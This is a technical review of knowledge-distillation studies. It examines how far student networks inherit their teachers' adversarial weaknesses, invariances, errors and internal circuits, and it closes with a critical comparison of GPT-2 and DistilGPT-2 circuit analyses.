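Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, compared students trained with output distillation, with FitNets-style hints at a middle layer, and with the contrastive method CRD at the penultimate layer. All three kinds of student also learned from the labels. The baseline was an independent student trained on the labels alone.

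Ojha and colleagues first compared the networks using Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a network's score for a class. For 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they checked whether the teacher's highlighted regions were more like the distilled student's or the independent student's. The distilled student's regions were more similar more than half the time with all three distillation methods, although hints had the smallest effect. Two networks can rely on the same region, such as a cat's face, but use different features of it, such as its outline or its fur, so this test provides little evidence about how the networks process the regions they share.

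A more demanding test uses adversarial images, which are ordinary images with changes too small for people to notice, chosen to make a particular network give a wrong answer. Ojha and colleagues calculated the changes from the teacher's gradients, kept the images that fooled the teacher, and tested the students on them. The table gives the percentage of these images that fooled each student. For the last row, the attack targeted an unrelated ResNet18 instead of the teacher.

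| Teacher and student | Independent | Output | Hints | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT to ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG19 to VGG11, unrelated attack | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

When both networks were convolutional, adversarial images designed to fool the teacher fooled every distilled student more often than the independent one. The distilled and independent students differed very little under the unrelated attack, so distillation had not simply made students easier to fool in general. The effect persisted when Ojha and colleagues chose training settings that left the distilled students no more accurate than the independent one, so higher accuracy does not explain it.

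The students still don't inherit most of the vulnerability. Every image in this test fools the teacher, so a perfect copy would score 100%. The ResNet18 trained by output distillation closes 14% of the gap between the independent student and that limit (7.8 of 55.8 points), and the VGG11 trained with hints closes 46%. The independent students also share many of the teacher's weaknesses without any contact with it, presumably because they learned from the same photographs. The test counts any change of answer, so an image that fools both student and teacher may lead them to different wrong answers.

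Hints had the largest effect for VGG11 and, on CIFAR-100, for a ShuffleNetV1 student with a WRN-40-2 teacher. The fooling rate for the ShuffleNetV1 student was 31.2% when trained independently, 48.6% with output distillation, 49.4% with CRD and 62.6% with hints. Matching a middle layer can therefore pass on a specific weakness better than matching outputs does. This may be because an adversarial change passes through the layers, and a student with the teacher's features at a middle layer will carry the disturbance in a similar form. But this is not a general rule, since hints had the smallest effect of the three methods for the ResNet18 student of ResNet50.

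A convolutional student inherited almost none of the vulnerability of its vision transformer (ViT) teacher. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 70.0% to between 70.4% and 70.6% depending on the method.

### What the student learns to ignore

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its answer the same. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore such changes. They trained its ResNet18 students only on photographs with normal colours. The table shows how often each student assigned the same class to a photograph and a recoloured version of it. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time.

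| Student | Teacher trained on altered colours | Ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Output distillation | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Hints | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| CRD | 79.4% | 71.3% |

Output distillation passed on about half of the teacher's advantage and CRD about two fifths, although neither student's training included the teacher's responses to recoloured photographs. The effect depends on the teacher, since an ordinary one produced little of it and training on artificially softened labels, with no teacher, raised the score only slightly. Higher accuracy can't explain a gain of eight to eleven points, because the distilled students were only about one point more accurate than the independent one.

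In hint distillation, which matches a middle layer, the student became no more invariant to colour with a colour-invariant teacher than with an ordinary one. Ojha and colleagues suggest that matching a middle layer leaves the rest of the student free to work differently from the teacher. When they repeated the experiment with matches at seven depths, from an early layer to the logits, the student's invariance increased with the depth of the matched layer.

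This is what we would see if the second of the four steps failed, so that the student had the teacher's features but its later layers didn't use them as the teacher's do. A simpler possibility is that the teacher's middle layer still responds to colour and only its later layers discard it, in which case even a perfect match at the middle layer wouldn't transfer the invariance. One could test this by recolouring images and measuring how much the teacher's matched features change. In both cases, the student's later layers have failed to learn something that the teacher's have.

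A similar experiment used random crops. When each of two crops covered 30% of a photograph, the independent student gave both the same class 50.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% after output distillation, 55.1% with CRD and 50.2% with hints. This evidence is weaker than the colour result because the students trained with output distillation and CRD were also more accurate (68.8% and 67.4%, compared with 64.8% for the independent student), and a network that recognises more objects will give more pairs of crops the same, correct class.

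A student that inherits its teacher's shape bias can also lose accuracy. When an image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, most convolutional networks classify it by the skin. Ojha and colleagues used a teacher trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which classified by shape in 81% of its correct decisions on such images. The independent student did so in 21%. Output distillation with a high weight raised this to 50%, but the student's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%. At a lower weight, accuracy stayed at 70.7%, but shape bias reached only 26%. Hints and CRD never raised it above 25%. An engineer who tunes distillation for accuracy would therefore choose the lower weight and get a student that resembles its teacher less.

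### Inputs of an unfamiliar kind

The fourth step requires the resemblance to hold on new kinds of input. In one experiment, the teacher was trained to recognise plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The students had the same architecture but were trained only on plain digits.

Ojha and colleagues measured accuracy and compared decision boundaries, where a network's answer changes from one class to another. They took three images at a time, had both networks classify points on the plane through those images, and calculated how much the resulting regions overlapped. An overlap of 1 means the regions are identical.

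| Student | Accuracy: plain | Coloured | Photographic | Overlap: plain | Coloured | Photographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.1% | 72.9% | 56.1% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Output | 98.9% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Hints | 99.1% | 97.1% | 64.1% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| CRD | 99.0% | 84.0% | 60.4% | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The students score almost the same on plain digits but differ by up to 24 points on coloured ones, where the student trained with hints comes closest to the teacher. This is the study's strongest result for feature matching, and it contrasts with the colour experiment on photographs, where hints had no effect. The set-ups differ in ways that may matter. In the digit experiment, the student has only four layers with weights, shares the teacher's architecture and is matched at the second layer, which leaves the two networks much less room to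 diverge.

Ojha and colleagues begin their explanation with linear classifiers. A label gives a student only the side of the boundary an example lies on, while the teacher's output also gives its distance from the boundary. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the training set contains 1 (negative) and 3 (positive). Any threshold between them fits the labels. If the teacher computes $x - 1.5$, its outputs are −0.5 and 1.5, and only one linear function of $x$ produces both. A linear student that matches these outputs must have the teacher's threshold of 1.5, so it also classifies 1.7 as positive, whereas a student trained independently could have a threshold of 2 and classify 1.7 as negative. In general, with $m$ input dimensions, matching a linear teacher on $m+1$ points determines all the student's weights, provided that no point is redundant.

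That proviso matters for unfamiliar inputs. In a grey image stored in three colour channels, a pixel has the same value in each channel, so matching a linear teacher on grey images fixes only the sum of each pixel's three weights, not how the student responds to red or blue. The linear argument therefore doesn't guarantee the result on coloured digits, although the measured boundaries did move towards the teacher's. Some of that movement follows from accuracy, since two networks that classify coloured digits correctly will have similar decision regions.

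The same doubt applies to tests on unusual pictures. With VGG19 as teacher and ResNet18 as student, Ojha and colleagues counted how often the two gave the same answer, right or wrong. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, agreement was 75.6% for the independent student and between 76.5% and 78.4% for the distilled ones. On stylised versions, it was 21.7% for the independent student, 28.8% with output distillation, 27.2% with hints and 30.8% with CRD. Agreement had more room to rise on the stylised pictures, and the distilled students may have agreed more with the teacher only because they recognised more of the pictures correctly. Comparing the teacher with a student of another teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would help to separate this effect from inheritance of the teacher's own behaviour.

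An experiment on recognising gender from faces shows that a student can also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. The teacher's training data contained no faces from one of seven racial groups, and it was least accurate on that group. A student trained without the teacher, on a different selection of faces, was about equally accurate on all groups. When it also learned from the teacher's outputs, its overall accuracy went up, but its accuracy improved less on the group missing from the teacher's data than on the others.

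Ojha and colleagues also looked for signs of the third step, computing the features as the teacher does. They used CKA to compare student and teacher layers at seven depths on 100 photographs. Distilled ResNet18 students resembled their ResNet50 teacher more than the independent student did, and output distillation had a larger effect than hints. Similarity also rose at layers that the loss didn't cover, which is stronger evidence of the third step than a rise at matched layers. With a transformer as teacher, only the outputs became more alike.

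### Planted cues

Photographs contain countless clues to their class, and nobody knows which of them a network uses. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by building images with cues of their own. They describe each image $x = g(z)$ as the product of a list of underlying factors $z$, called latents, such as an object's shape and its background. A network $f$ uses mechanism $I$, a subset of these factors, on a given image if

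$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

In words, changing anything outside $I$ leaves the output the same. Any set that contains $I$ also meets this condition, so the smallest such set is the informative choice. An image with one factor changed and the others held fixed is a counterfactual: it shows what the scene would have looked like otherwise. On this view, distillation succeeds if the student and teacher give the same outputs on all such images.

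This definition covers which facts about the input a network depends on, but not how the network uses them. Programs A, B and C, described earlier, add three digits by different steps. On digits, all three depend on the same three numbers and return the same sum, so they share a mechanism by Wu and colleagues' definition. A test on larger numbers would reveal Program C's lookup table, but no test of the answers could separate A from B, which differ in how they use a stored sum.

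The main experiment combined three cues. Each image joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, paired so that each type of clothing always went with the same class of photograph. A box of random pixels covered part of the photograph, at a position that also depended on the class. A dataset could contain any one, two or all three of these cues, which gave seven versions. Wu and colleagues trained teachers and students on all 49 combinations of teacher and student datasets and tested each combination on all seven versions, which gave 343 results for each loss. They repeated every run with three random seeds. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, and the students learned only from the teacher, without labels.

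They compared output distillation with CRD and with Jacobian matching. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on each output probability. Jacobian matching adds to the output loss the penalty

$$\|J_s(x) - J_t(x)\|^2$$

The penalty extends the match to the neighbourhood of each training image. If $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, then to a first approximation

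$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_s(x+\epsilon) - f_t(x+\epsilon)\|^2 \approx \|f_s(x) - f_t(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J_s(x) - J_t(x)\|^2$$

so matching outputs and Jacobians amounts to matching outputs on slightly noisy copies of each image. In principle this can catch a shortcut that the output loss misses. A student that reads a mark in the corner responds to changes in the corner pixels, and a teacher that doesn't use the mark won't, even on training images where the mark always agrees with the answer. The penalty has a blind spot, however. For two classes, the derivative of a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. When both networks are confident, both Jacobians are nearly zero, whatever the networks rely on.

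With output distillation, students favoured the simplest cue. When both datasets contained the box, students learned to read it with almost perfect accuracy and neglected the photograph and the clothing. Their teachers also favoured the box. But a student could learn to use the clothing if its own training data contained it alongside the box, even though the teacher's data had no clothing cue. A teacher that reads the box labels such images correctly, so the student can learn to predict those labels from a cue the teacher never learned to use.

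Jacobian matching had modest effects. It made students less likely to pick up cues found only in their own data and more likely to respond to cues found only in the teacher's data. Student and teacher outputs became more alike when both were trained on the same version of the dataset, but often less alike when the versions differed.

CRD is the only one of the three that matches hidden features, and it brought student outputs closest to the teacher's across all the tests. It strongly suppressed the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. But it could hold back learning even when student and teacher data shared a cue, and its students lost around 40% in accuracy. Wu and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of epochs, so longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

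The low accuracy makes the closeness harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured closeness as the divergence from teacher to student, which becomes very large when the student confidently disagrees. If the teacher is certain of a class to which the student gives a probability of 0.0001, the divergence is 9.2. If a student has learned nothing and gives ten classes equal probability, the divergence never exceeds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. A student with uncertain predictions can thus appear closer to its teacher than a confident student that behaves differently. This may partly explain why CRD students were closer, so the result is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than the ranking suggests.

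A second experiment recreated the situation in the earlier XOR example, where a student answers from a shortcut because the shortcut always agrees with the teacher. The inputs were strings of bits, and the correct answer was the parity of certain bits, meaning whether they contained an odd or even number of ones (XOR is the two-bit case). A few extra control bits determined which bits to count. The teacher had learned this rule from data without shortcuts. In the student's data, an easier parity over other bits gave the same answer in some fraction of the examples.

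As that fraction grew, students took longer to learn the teacher's rule. When the shortcut worked in every example, they never learned the rule, however well the teacher had learned it. Jacobian matching sped up learning in the mixed cases, but students still didn't learn the rule when the shortcut always worked. A shortcut like the one in the XOR example can therefore arise in ordinary training, although here it displaced the rule altogether only when it was perfectly reliable. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their results as general, because they depend on the type of data.

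### Controls that remove the teacher

A student can also agree with its teacher because both started from the same weights. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025, revised 2026) gave most of their students the teacher's architecture and initial random weights. They compared these students with two controls. One started from the same weights but learned without a teacher, with the training data in a different order. The other used the distillation loss with an uninformative target, which for output distillation meant equal probabilities for all classes.

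The controls measure how often a student agrees with its teacher without distillation. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a ResNet50 and its teacher were each wrong on about 40% of test images. The control with the same starting weights gave the teacher's answer on 85% of the test images, and output distillation raised this by only 0.2 points. If agreement had been compared only with chance, most of that 85% would have seemed to come from the teacher.

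Mason-Williams and colleagues count transfer only when students are significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of four measures of output similarity. How much transfer they found depended on how well the teacher fitted its training data. The Tiny ImageNet teacher was right on 99.98% of its training images, so its outputs on them were almost identical to the labels and gave the student little extra information. When they trained the teacher on heavily altered images, its training accuracy was 84%, and distillation reduced the student's disagreement with the teacher on the test set from 19.6% to 13.6%.

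They tested feature matching on NanoGPT, a small language model with six transformer blocks that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The matching loss compared the student's and teacher's outputs at one block, either block 4 or block 5. The table shows the percentage of test characters on which student and teacher disagreed as the weight of this loss increased. It lists 25.2% for the control, which learned without a teacher.

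| Weight of matching | Block 4 | Block 4, uninformative target | Block 5 | Block 5, uninformative target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| 0.9 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 20.4 | 28.0 |

At the two higher weights, students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were on all four measures. Matching at block 5 had the larger effect, but output distillation at the highest weight had an even larger one (18.2%). As with colour invariance, matching nearer the output passed on more of the teacher's behaviour.

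The result for block 4 is doubtful because the figures listed for the control without a teacher are identical to those the same paper gives for Pico-GPT, a network half as wide. For NanoGPT, the figure for this control is 24.6% in another of the paper's experiments. If that is the right comparison, block 4 shows no gain in agreement at a weight of 0.5 and only half a point at 0.9. The effect of block 5 remains, at 4.2 points. All these students had the same teacher, so the results don't show how the effect varies between teachers.

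Accuracy gains were again a poor indicator of whether a student had absorbed the teacher's features. With block 4, the most accurate student (57.8%) had matched an uninformative target.

### Agreement on mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately for the teacher's correct answers and its mistakes. Feature matching at each block raised agreement more on the mistakes than on the correct answers, and the effect was stronger at block 5. With output distillation, agreement rose by up to 10 points on the mistakes and by just over 2 on the correct answers. They call this negative asymmetric transfer, and warn that distillation may pass on a teacher's faults more readily than its strengths.

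The imbalance could arise even if training doesn't favour errors, because networks with similar accuracy already agree on most of what the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for improvement. Suppose that the control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the teacher's correct answers and 56% of its mistakes, figures that fit the overall disagreement for NanoGPT. A student that removes a quarter of the disagreements in each group raises agreement by 2.5 percentage points on the correct answers and 11 on the mistakes, which is almost exactly the pattern that Mason-Williams and colleagues report.

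For output distillation, they trace the copying of errors to the gradient. With weight $\alpha$ on the teacher, the loss for one example is lowest when the student's probability for class $k$ is

$$p_k^{s} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p_k^{t}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the teacher gives 60% to a wrong class and 30% to the right one, a student with $\alpha = 0.9$ should give them 54% and 37%, and so repeat the mistake. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it should give them 6% and 93%. There is no corresponding derivation for feature matching.

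Students can copy a specific error planted in their teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a NanoGPT teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". Given unaltered test prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. The control trained without a teacher wrote "tha" about 106 times, perhaps as the beginning of words like "that". Students trained by output distillation wrote it 106 times at a distillation weight of 0.1, 199 times at 0.5 and 436 times at 0.9. Shared data and starting weights can't explain this increase, because the controls had them too.

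Mistakes are the most useful part of the evidence about mechanism, because two networks that are both right will agree however they work, whereas there are many ways to be wrong. The increased agreement on mistakes after matching block 5 therefore suggests that the student had acquired something particular to its teacher. But a student can copy a mistake and still produce it differently. A network may write "tha" because an attention head attends to an earlier "th", or because a late MLP layer makes "a" more likely after "h". Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether a student reuses its teacher's internal features. Wu and colleagues suggest looking for the circuits that process each cue, which would show how a network uses the cue as well as whether it does.

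## The circuits of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 compared

Two pairs of researchers have looked for GPT-2's circuits inside DistilGPT-2, which has the same width as GPT-2 but six layers instead of 12. Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied how the two networks choose between names and compare years. Haskins and Adams concentrated on how the networks continue number sequences. The implications of these results for feature matching depend on how DistilGPT-2's developer, Hugging Face, trained it.

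### The training of DistilGPT-2

Both studies describe DistilGPT-2's training as output distillation combined with ordinary next-word prediction, but the training may also have included the cosine loss on the last hidden state. DistilBERT's training used that loss, and Hugging Face said it used the same method for GPT-2. The model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, describes the procedure only as "similar to" DistilBERT's and lists no loss terms.

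Hugging Face probably used the cosine loss for DistilGPT-2, but its code doesn't prove it. According to Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), one folder holds the original training code for all the company's distilled models. In Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019), a version of that code from shortly before DistilGPT-2's release, the cosine loss is optional and off by default, and the scripts handle only BERT and its variant RoBERTa.

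The answer isn't very important, because matching the last hidden state adds little to output distillation. GPT-2 multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix $V$, which turns 768 numbers into about 50,000 logits. If the student kept the same $V$ and produced the same logits, then $Vh_s = Vh_t$, and since $V$ almost certainly maps different hidden states to different logits, $h_s = h_t$. Training changes the student's output weights and neither loss reaches zero, so the cosine term can still have an effect. But neither loss directly constrains the middle layers or the attention maps. DistilGPT-2 is therefore at most a test of the weakest form of feature matching, and it can't show what matching at several depths would do.

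The starting weights may matter more. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that DistilGPT-2 started from every other layer of GPT-2. For DistilBERT, Hugging Face's code copied these:

| Student layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher layer it starts from | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The code and both circuit studies number layers and heads from zero, so L9H1 means the second head in the tenth layer. This code doesn't document whether Hugging Face used the same list for GPT-2, but several of the circuit results fit that list closely.

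### Choosing between two names

The first task, described earlier, is to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka made 1,000 such sentences from 15 templates and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. GPT-2's margin averaged 2.94, and it preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2's margin averaged −0.47, and it preferred the right name 35.2% of the time. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the student systematically favours the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may simply favour names that occur more often, but they didn't test this.

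To find where the answer comes from, the researchers measured each component's direct contribution to the margin by multiplying its output by the network's output weights. GPT-2's layer 9 contributes 2.74, while no layer of DistilGPT-2 contributes more than 0.017.

GPT-2's last step depends on name-mover heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and copy it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for a replacement for each of five such heads among the 20 student components with the largest direct contributions. Some student heads had similar attention patterns, with correlations of up to 0.78. But a name mover has to attend more to the right name than to the repeated one, and none of the student heads kept any of the teacher's preference, though the table lists no value for the pair with the highest correlation. An attention pattern covers every pair of positions in the sentence,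 so two heads can have similar patterns overall and still differ on the two names.

They also patched the seven student heads that have the same numbers as heads in GPT-2's circuit, and recovered almost none of the behaviour. They count the circuit's other 19 heads as missing from the student, because those heads are in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11 and the student has only six layers.

The copied layers cast doubt on both points. If the list above applies, the copy of GPT-2's L4H11, a head that attends to the previous token, would be the student's L2H11, so patching the student's L4H11 doesn't test what became of it. The listed layers also contain 15 of the circuit's 26 heads, including at least one from each of its seven functional groups. Three of these heads are name movers, so the student would have started training with copies of them, and having fewer layers would not be enough to explain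 why none of the copies works.

Haskins and Adams studied the same task and found the same failure, with margins of 3.26 for the teacher and −0.29 for the student on 100 examples. They nevertheless report student counterparts for four kinds of head. One counterpart, the student's L5H2, loosely matches the teacher's name mover L9H9. Its attention pattern has a similar structure, but it attends much less to the right name.

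The two studies seem to disagree about whether a name mover survives, but they searched differently. Haskins and Adams compared attention patterns by eye, while Faumi and Sumanathilaka required a preference for the right name, and their search selected candidates only in the student's first two layers. L5H2 would have started as a copy of GPT-2's L11H2, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka list as a name mover. Both sets of results are compatible with L5H2 being a weak remnant of that head in a student that can't do the task. Checking this would require testing whether L5H2 still copies the name it attends to.

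### Comparing years

The second task uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two digits above 32 make a correct ending. Faumi and Sumanathilaka added up the probability each network gave to correct endings. The average was 0.855 for GPT-2 and 0.750 for DistilGPT-2, so they conclude that the student retains 87.7% of the teacher's performance. This ratio overstates how much the student retains, because a network that gave all 100 possible endings the same probability would still score 0.67 on the example above.

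In GPT-2, early heads encode the starting year and heads in layers 9 to 11 carry out the comparison. The largest direct contributions come from head L9H1 and the MLPs of layers 9 and 10 in GPT-2, and from head L4H1 and the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 in the student, DistilGPT-2. The attention patterns of L9H1 and L4H1 have an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student remapped the comparison into its fewer layers.

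Copying is a simpler explanation, since L4H1 would have started with the weights of L9H1. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a student that learned the comparison afresh would have been no more likely to put it in head 1 than in any of the other eleven. Haskins and Adams matched seven heads in GPT-2 with heads in DistilGPT-2 over their two tasks. Four kept their head numbers and moved to the layers the list predicts: L4H4 to L2H4, L4H11 to L2H11, L7H11 to L3H11, and L9H1 to L4H1. If head numbers agreed only by chance, four or more of the seven would agree about once in 700 cases.

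The similar attention patterns also don't show that the two heads pass on the same information. In four of the five examples that Faumi and Sumanathilaka print, both heads put less than a quarter of their attention on the starting year's last two digits, so the correlation also reflects where the rest of the attention goes.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka provide causal evidence for the early part of the circuit. They patched one head at a time from normal prompts into corrupted ones. Restoring L0H1 raised the probability of a later year by 0.332 in GPT-2 and 0.283 in DistilGPT-2. Restoring L1H5 raised it by 0.305 and 0.255, respectively. Copying does not readily explain the L1H5 result, because the student's layer 1 would have come from GPT-2's layer 2. Either the student learned this function during training, or GPT-2's L2H5 already had something like it.

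They did not test the causal path from these heads through the comparison to the answer, and they acknowledge that a full account of the circuit's survival would require that test. They also note that they studied only two circuits in one pair of networks.

They tentatively explain the contrast between the tasks by suggesting that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. The number of successive steps might make the difference, since choosing a name takes three stages (detecting, suppressing and copying), while the year task mainly requires encoding a year and comparing. The position of those steps in GPT-2 can't explain the contrast, because both circuits rely on heads in layers 9 to 11. But six layers would seem to leave room for either sequence, so the explanation also needs a reason why training didn't find a sequence for names.

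### Continuing a sequence of numbers

In the main task of Haskins and Adams, the network reads a text containing a sequence such as 1, 2, 3 and has to predict 4. The margin, which is the logit of the right number minus that of the last number given, was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. Both networks can therefore do this task, which is not true of the name task.

To find the circuit, Haskins and Adams ablated one component at a time, using averages over corrupted prompts, and kept the components whose removal reduced the margin below 80% of its original value. They then worked out what each important head does and paired heads with similar roles. The last two columns show how much removing each head changes the margin.

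| Role | Teacher | Student | Change in teacher | Change in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to earlier similar items | L1H5 | None found | −27.8% | |
| Detect the numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | −33.2% | −87.7% |
| Move them to the last position | L7H11 | L3H11 | −41.6% | −72.8% |
| Find the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | −34.9% | −77.6% |

These results are the best evidence in either study that a student carries out its teacher's steps in the same order. Patching confirmed the roles of the detecting and moving heads. A probe at the last position decoded the whole sequence in 70.1% of cases at GPT-2's layer 7 and 59.9% at the student's layer 3, the layers that contain the moving heads. One layer earlier, the probe's accuracy was 4.7% in the student but 41.4% in GPT-2, which suggests that other components in GPT-2 had already moved some of the information.

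Haskins and Adams also translated the output of the last pair of heads into scores for each word in the vocabulary. The correct next number was among the top five for GPT-2's L9H1 in 87% of examples, and for the student's L4H1 in 97%. The last number given was among the top five in 59% of examples for GPT-2's head, but only 4% for the student's. The student's head therefore still promotes the next number but has largely stopped promoting the last one given. L4H1 is also the head that Faumi and Sumanathilaka found in the year task, which likewise requires a larger number than the one given, so the two studies may have found the same surviving component rather than two independent ones.

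Some parts of GPT-2 have no counterpart in the student. Besides L1H5, Haskins and Adams point to the MLP in layer 8, which pushes GPT-2 towards repeating the last number. They suggest that distillation dropped L1H5 because it isn't crucial, and filtered out the MLP because it is counterproductive. But layers 1 and 8 are not on the list of copied layers, so the student may never have had these parts.

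They also argue that the student's layer 4 MLP merges the functions of GPT-2's MLPs in layers 9 and 10, because its activations resemble both (cosine similarities of 0.634 and 0.687). The student's MLP would have started as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9 MLP. If GPT-2's two MLPs already resemble each other, a student MLP that resembles one will tend to resemble the other, even without any merging. One would have to compare GPT-2's two MLPs with each other to judge whether the similarities are evidence of merging.

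Haskins and Adams conclude from the student's larger percentages that it has fewer backups and is less robust. The percentages are larger partly because the student starts with a smaller margin. Removing the moving head lowers the margin by similar amounts, about 2.5 logits in GPT-2 and 2.7 in the student. The gap between the models is larger for the detecting heads (2.0 against 3.3) and for the heads that find the next number (2.1 against 2.9).

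### High scores for a student that fails

On ordinary text, DistilGPT-2 looks much like GPT-2. Besides the average CKA of 0.921, Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured an average cosine similarity of 0.894 between attention patterns. Both figures compare layers at the same relative depth. The six layer pairs they list for CKA are the same as those on the list of copied layers, so the CKA score compares each student layer with the teacher layer it was probably initialized from.

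They calculated CKA on short stories, not on the prompts for either task, and averaged each layer's activations over all the words in a story. The name task depends on information at one position in one kind of sentence. Averaging over words can hide that information, and so can CKA's bias towards high-variance directions. The mean of 0.921 also hides a decline with depth, from nearly 1 at the first pair of layers to 0.790 at the last. But this decline applies equally to both tasks, so it doesn't indicate that the student can compare years but can't choose a name.

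Haskins and Adams designed a score that takes the task into account. For each component $c$, they measure how much the margin falls when they ablate it, and divide by the largest such fall in the same network. The result is the component's influence $I(c)$, between 0 and 1. They pair every teacher component $c_t$ with the student component $c_s$ whose activations are most similar, and call this similarity $S$. With $M$ as the set of pairs, the alignment score is

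$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_t,\,c_s)\in M} S(c_t,c_s)\,\Big(1 - \big|I_t(c_t) - I_s(c_s)\big|\Big)$$

A pair scores well if its two components have similar activations and matter equally for the task. When Haskins and Adams added increasing noise to the student's activations, the score fell to about 0.2, so it detects severe damage.

The table lists their alignment scores next to the average margins, which follow from the means and gaps they report. Word sequences are like number sequences, but with words. Minitron is a student of the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

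| Student and task | Teacher's margin | Student's margin | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2, numbers | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
| DistilGPT-2, word sequences | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
| DistilGPT-2, names | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |
| DistilBERT, numbers | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.887 |
| DistilBERT, names | 3.15 | 1.35 | 0.880 |
| DistilBERT, word sequences | −0.08 | −0.73 | 0.841 |
| Minitron, numbers | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.978 |
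| Minitron, factual questions | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.981 |

On the name task, DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong answer and DistilBERT the right one, yet DistilGPT-2 has the higher alignment score, 0.918. Haskins and Adams see such mismatches as evidence that performance is a poor guide to internal computation. They are right that two networks can reach the same answer by different steps. But if two networks give opposite answers to the same input, their steps must differ somewhere. DistilGPT-2's score must therefore come mostly from components that don't decide the answer.

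The formula explains how this can happen. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and each of these 156 components has equal weight in the average. Suppose that ten heads have an influence of 1, that all the others have none, and that every similarity is 0.95. A student that reproduced all the influences would score 0.95. If the student's counterparts of the ten heads had no influence at all, and its other matched components had none either, the score would still be

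$$0.95 \times \frac{146}{156} \approx 0.89$$

Losing the entire circuit would therefore lower the score by only 0.06. Weighting each pair by the influence of its components would make the score more sensitive to the circuit.

The score also depends on how Haskins and Adams scaled influence and paired components. In a test on 100 examples of the number task, the score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 varied between 0.812 and 0.948 with these choices, but the order of the three teacher-student pairs stayed the same. The score of 0.765 for GPT-2 with DistilBERT on the number task is a more useful comparison. These networks have different architectures and neither learned from the other, so two networks can score well above zero without any transfer between them.

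### DistilBERT and Minitron

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of their study on two other teacher-student pairs to see whether the results generalise. They describe DistilBERT's objective as a standard distillation loss, but its published recipe includes the cosine loss. DistilBERT is the only student in the three pairs known to have been trained with feature matching.

They found that the last MLP has very similar activations in BERT and DistilBERT on the number task (cosine similarity 0.928), but removing it reduces BERT's margin by 76.7% and DistilBERT's by only 5.0%. The student therefore depends far less on this MLP than its teacher does, even though the cosine loss applies to the hidden state at the end of the same layer.

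Neither network does the task well, which weakens this evidence. On 100 examples, the margins were 1.17 for BERT and 0.49 for DistilBERT. On a larger set of 384, DistilBERT's margin was slightly negative. Small margins make percentage changes unstable, and a circuit is hard to identify when a network does the task poorly. The features may also match without contributing to this task, which would be less surprising than if the student failed to use them on a task it does well.

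DistilBERT succeeds on names with only six layers, the same number as DistilGPT-2, so six layers are enough for some transformers. BERT reads text in both directions, which may let it solve the task in fewer successive steps than GPT-2 needs. An explanation of DistilGPT-2's failure therefore has to consider its architecture or training as well as its depth.

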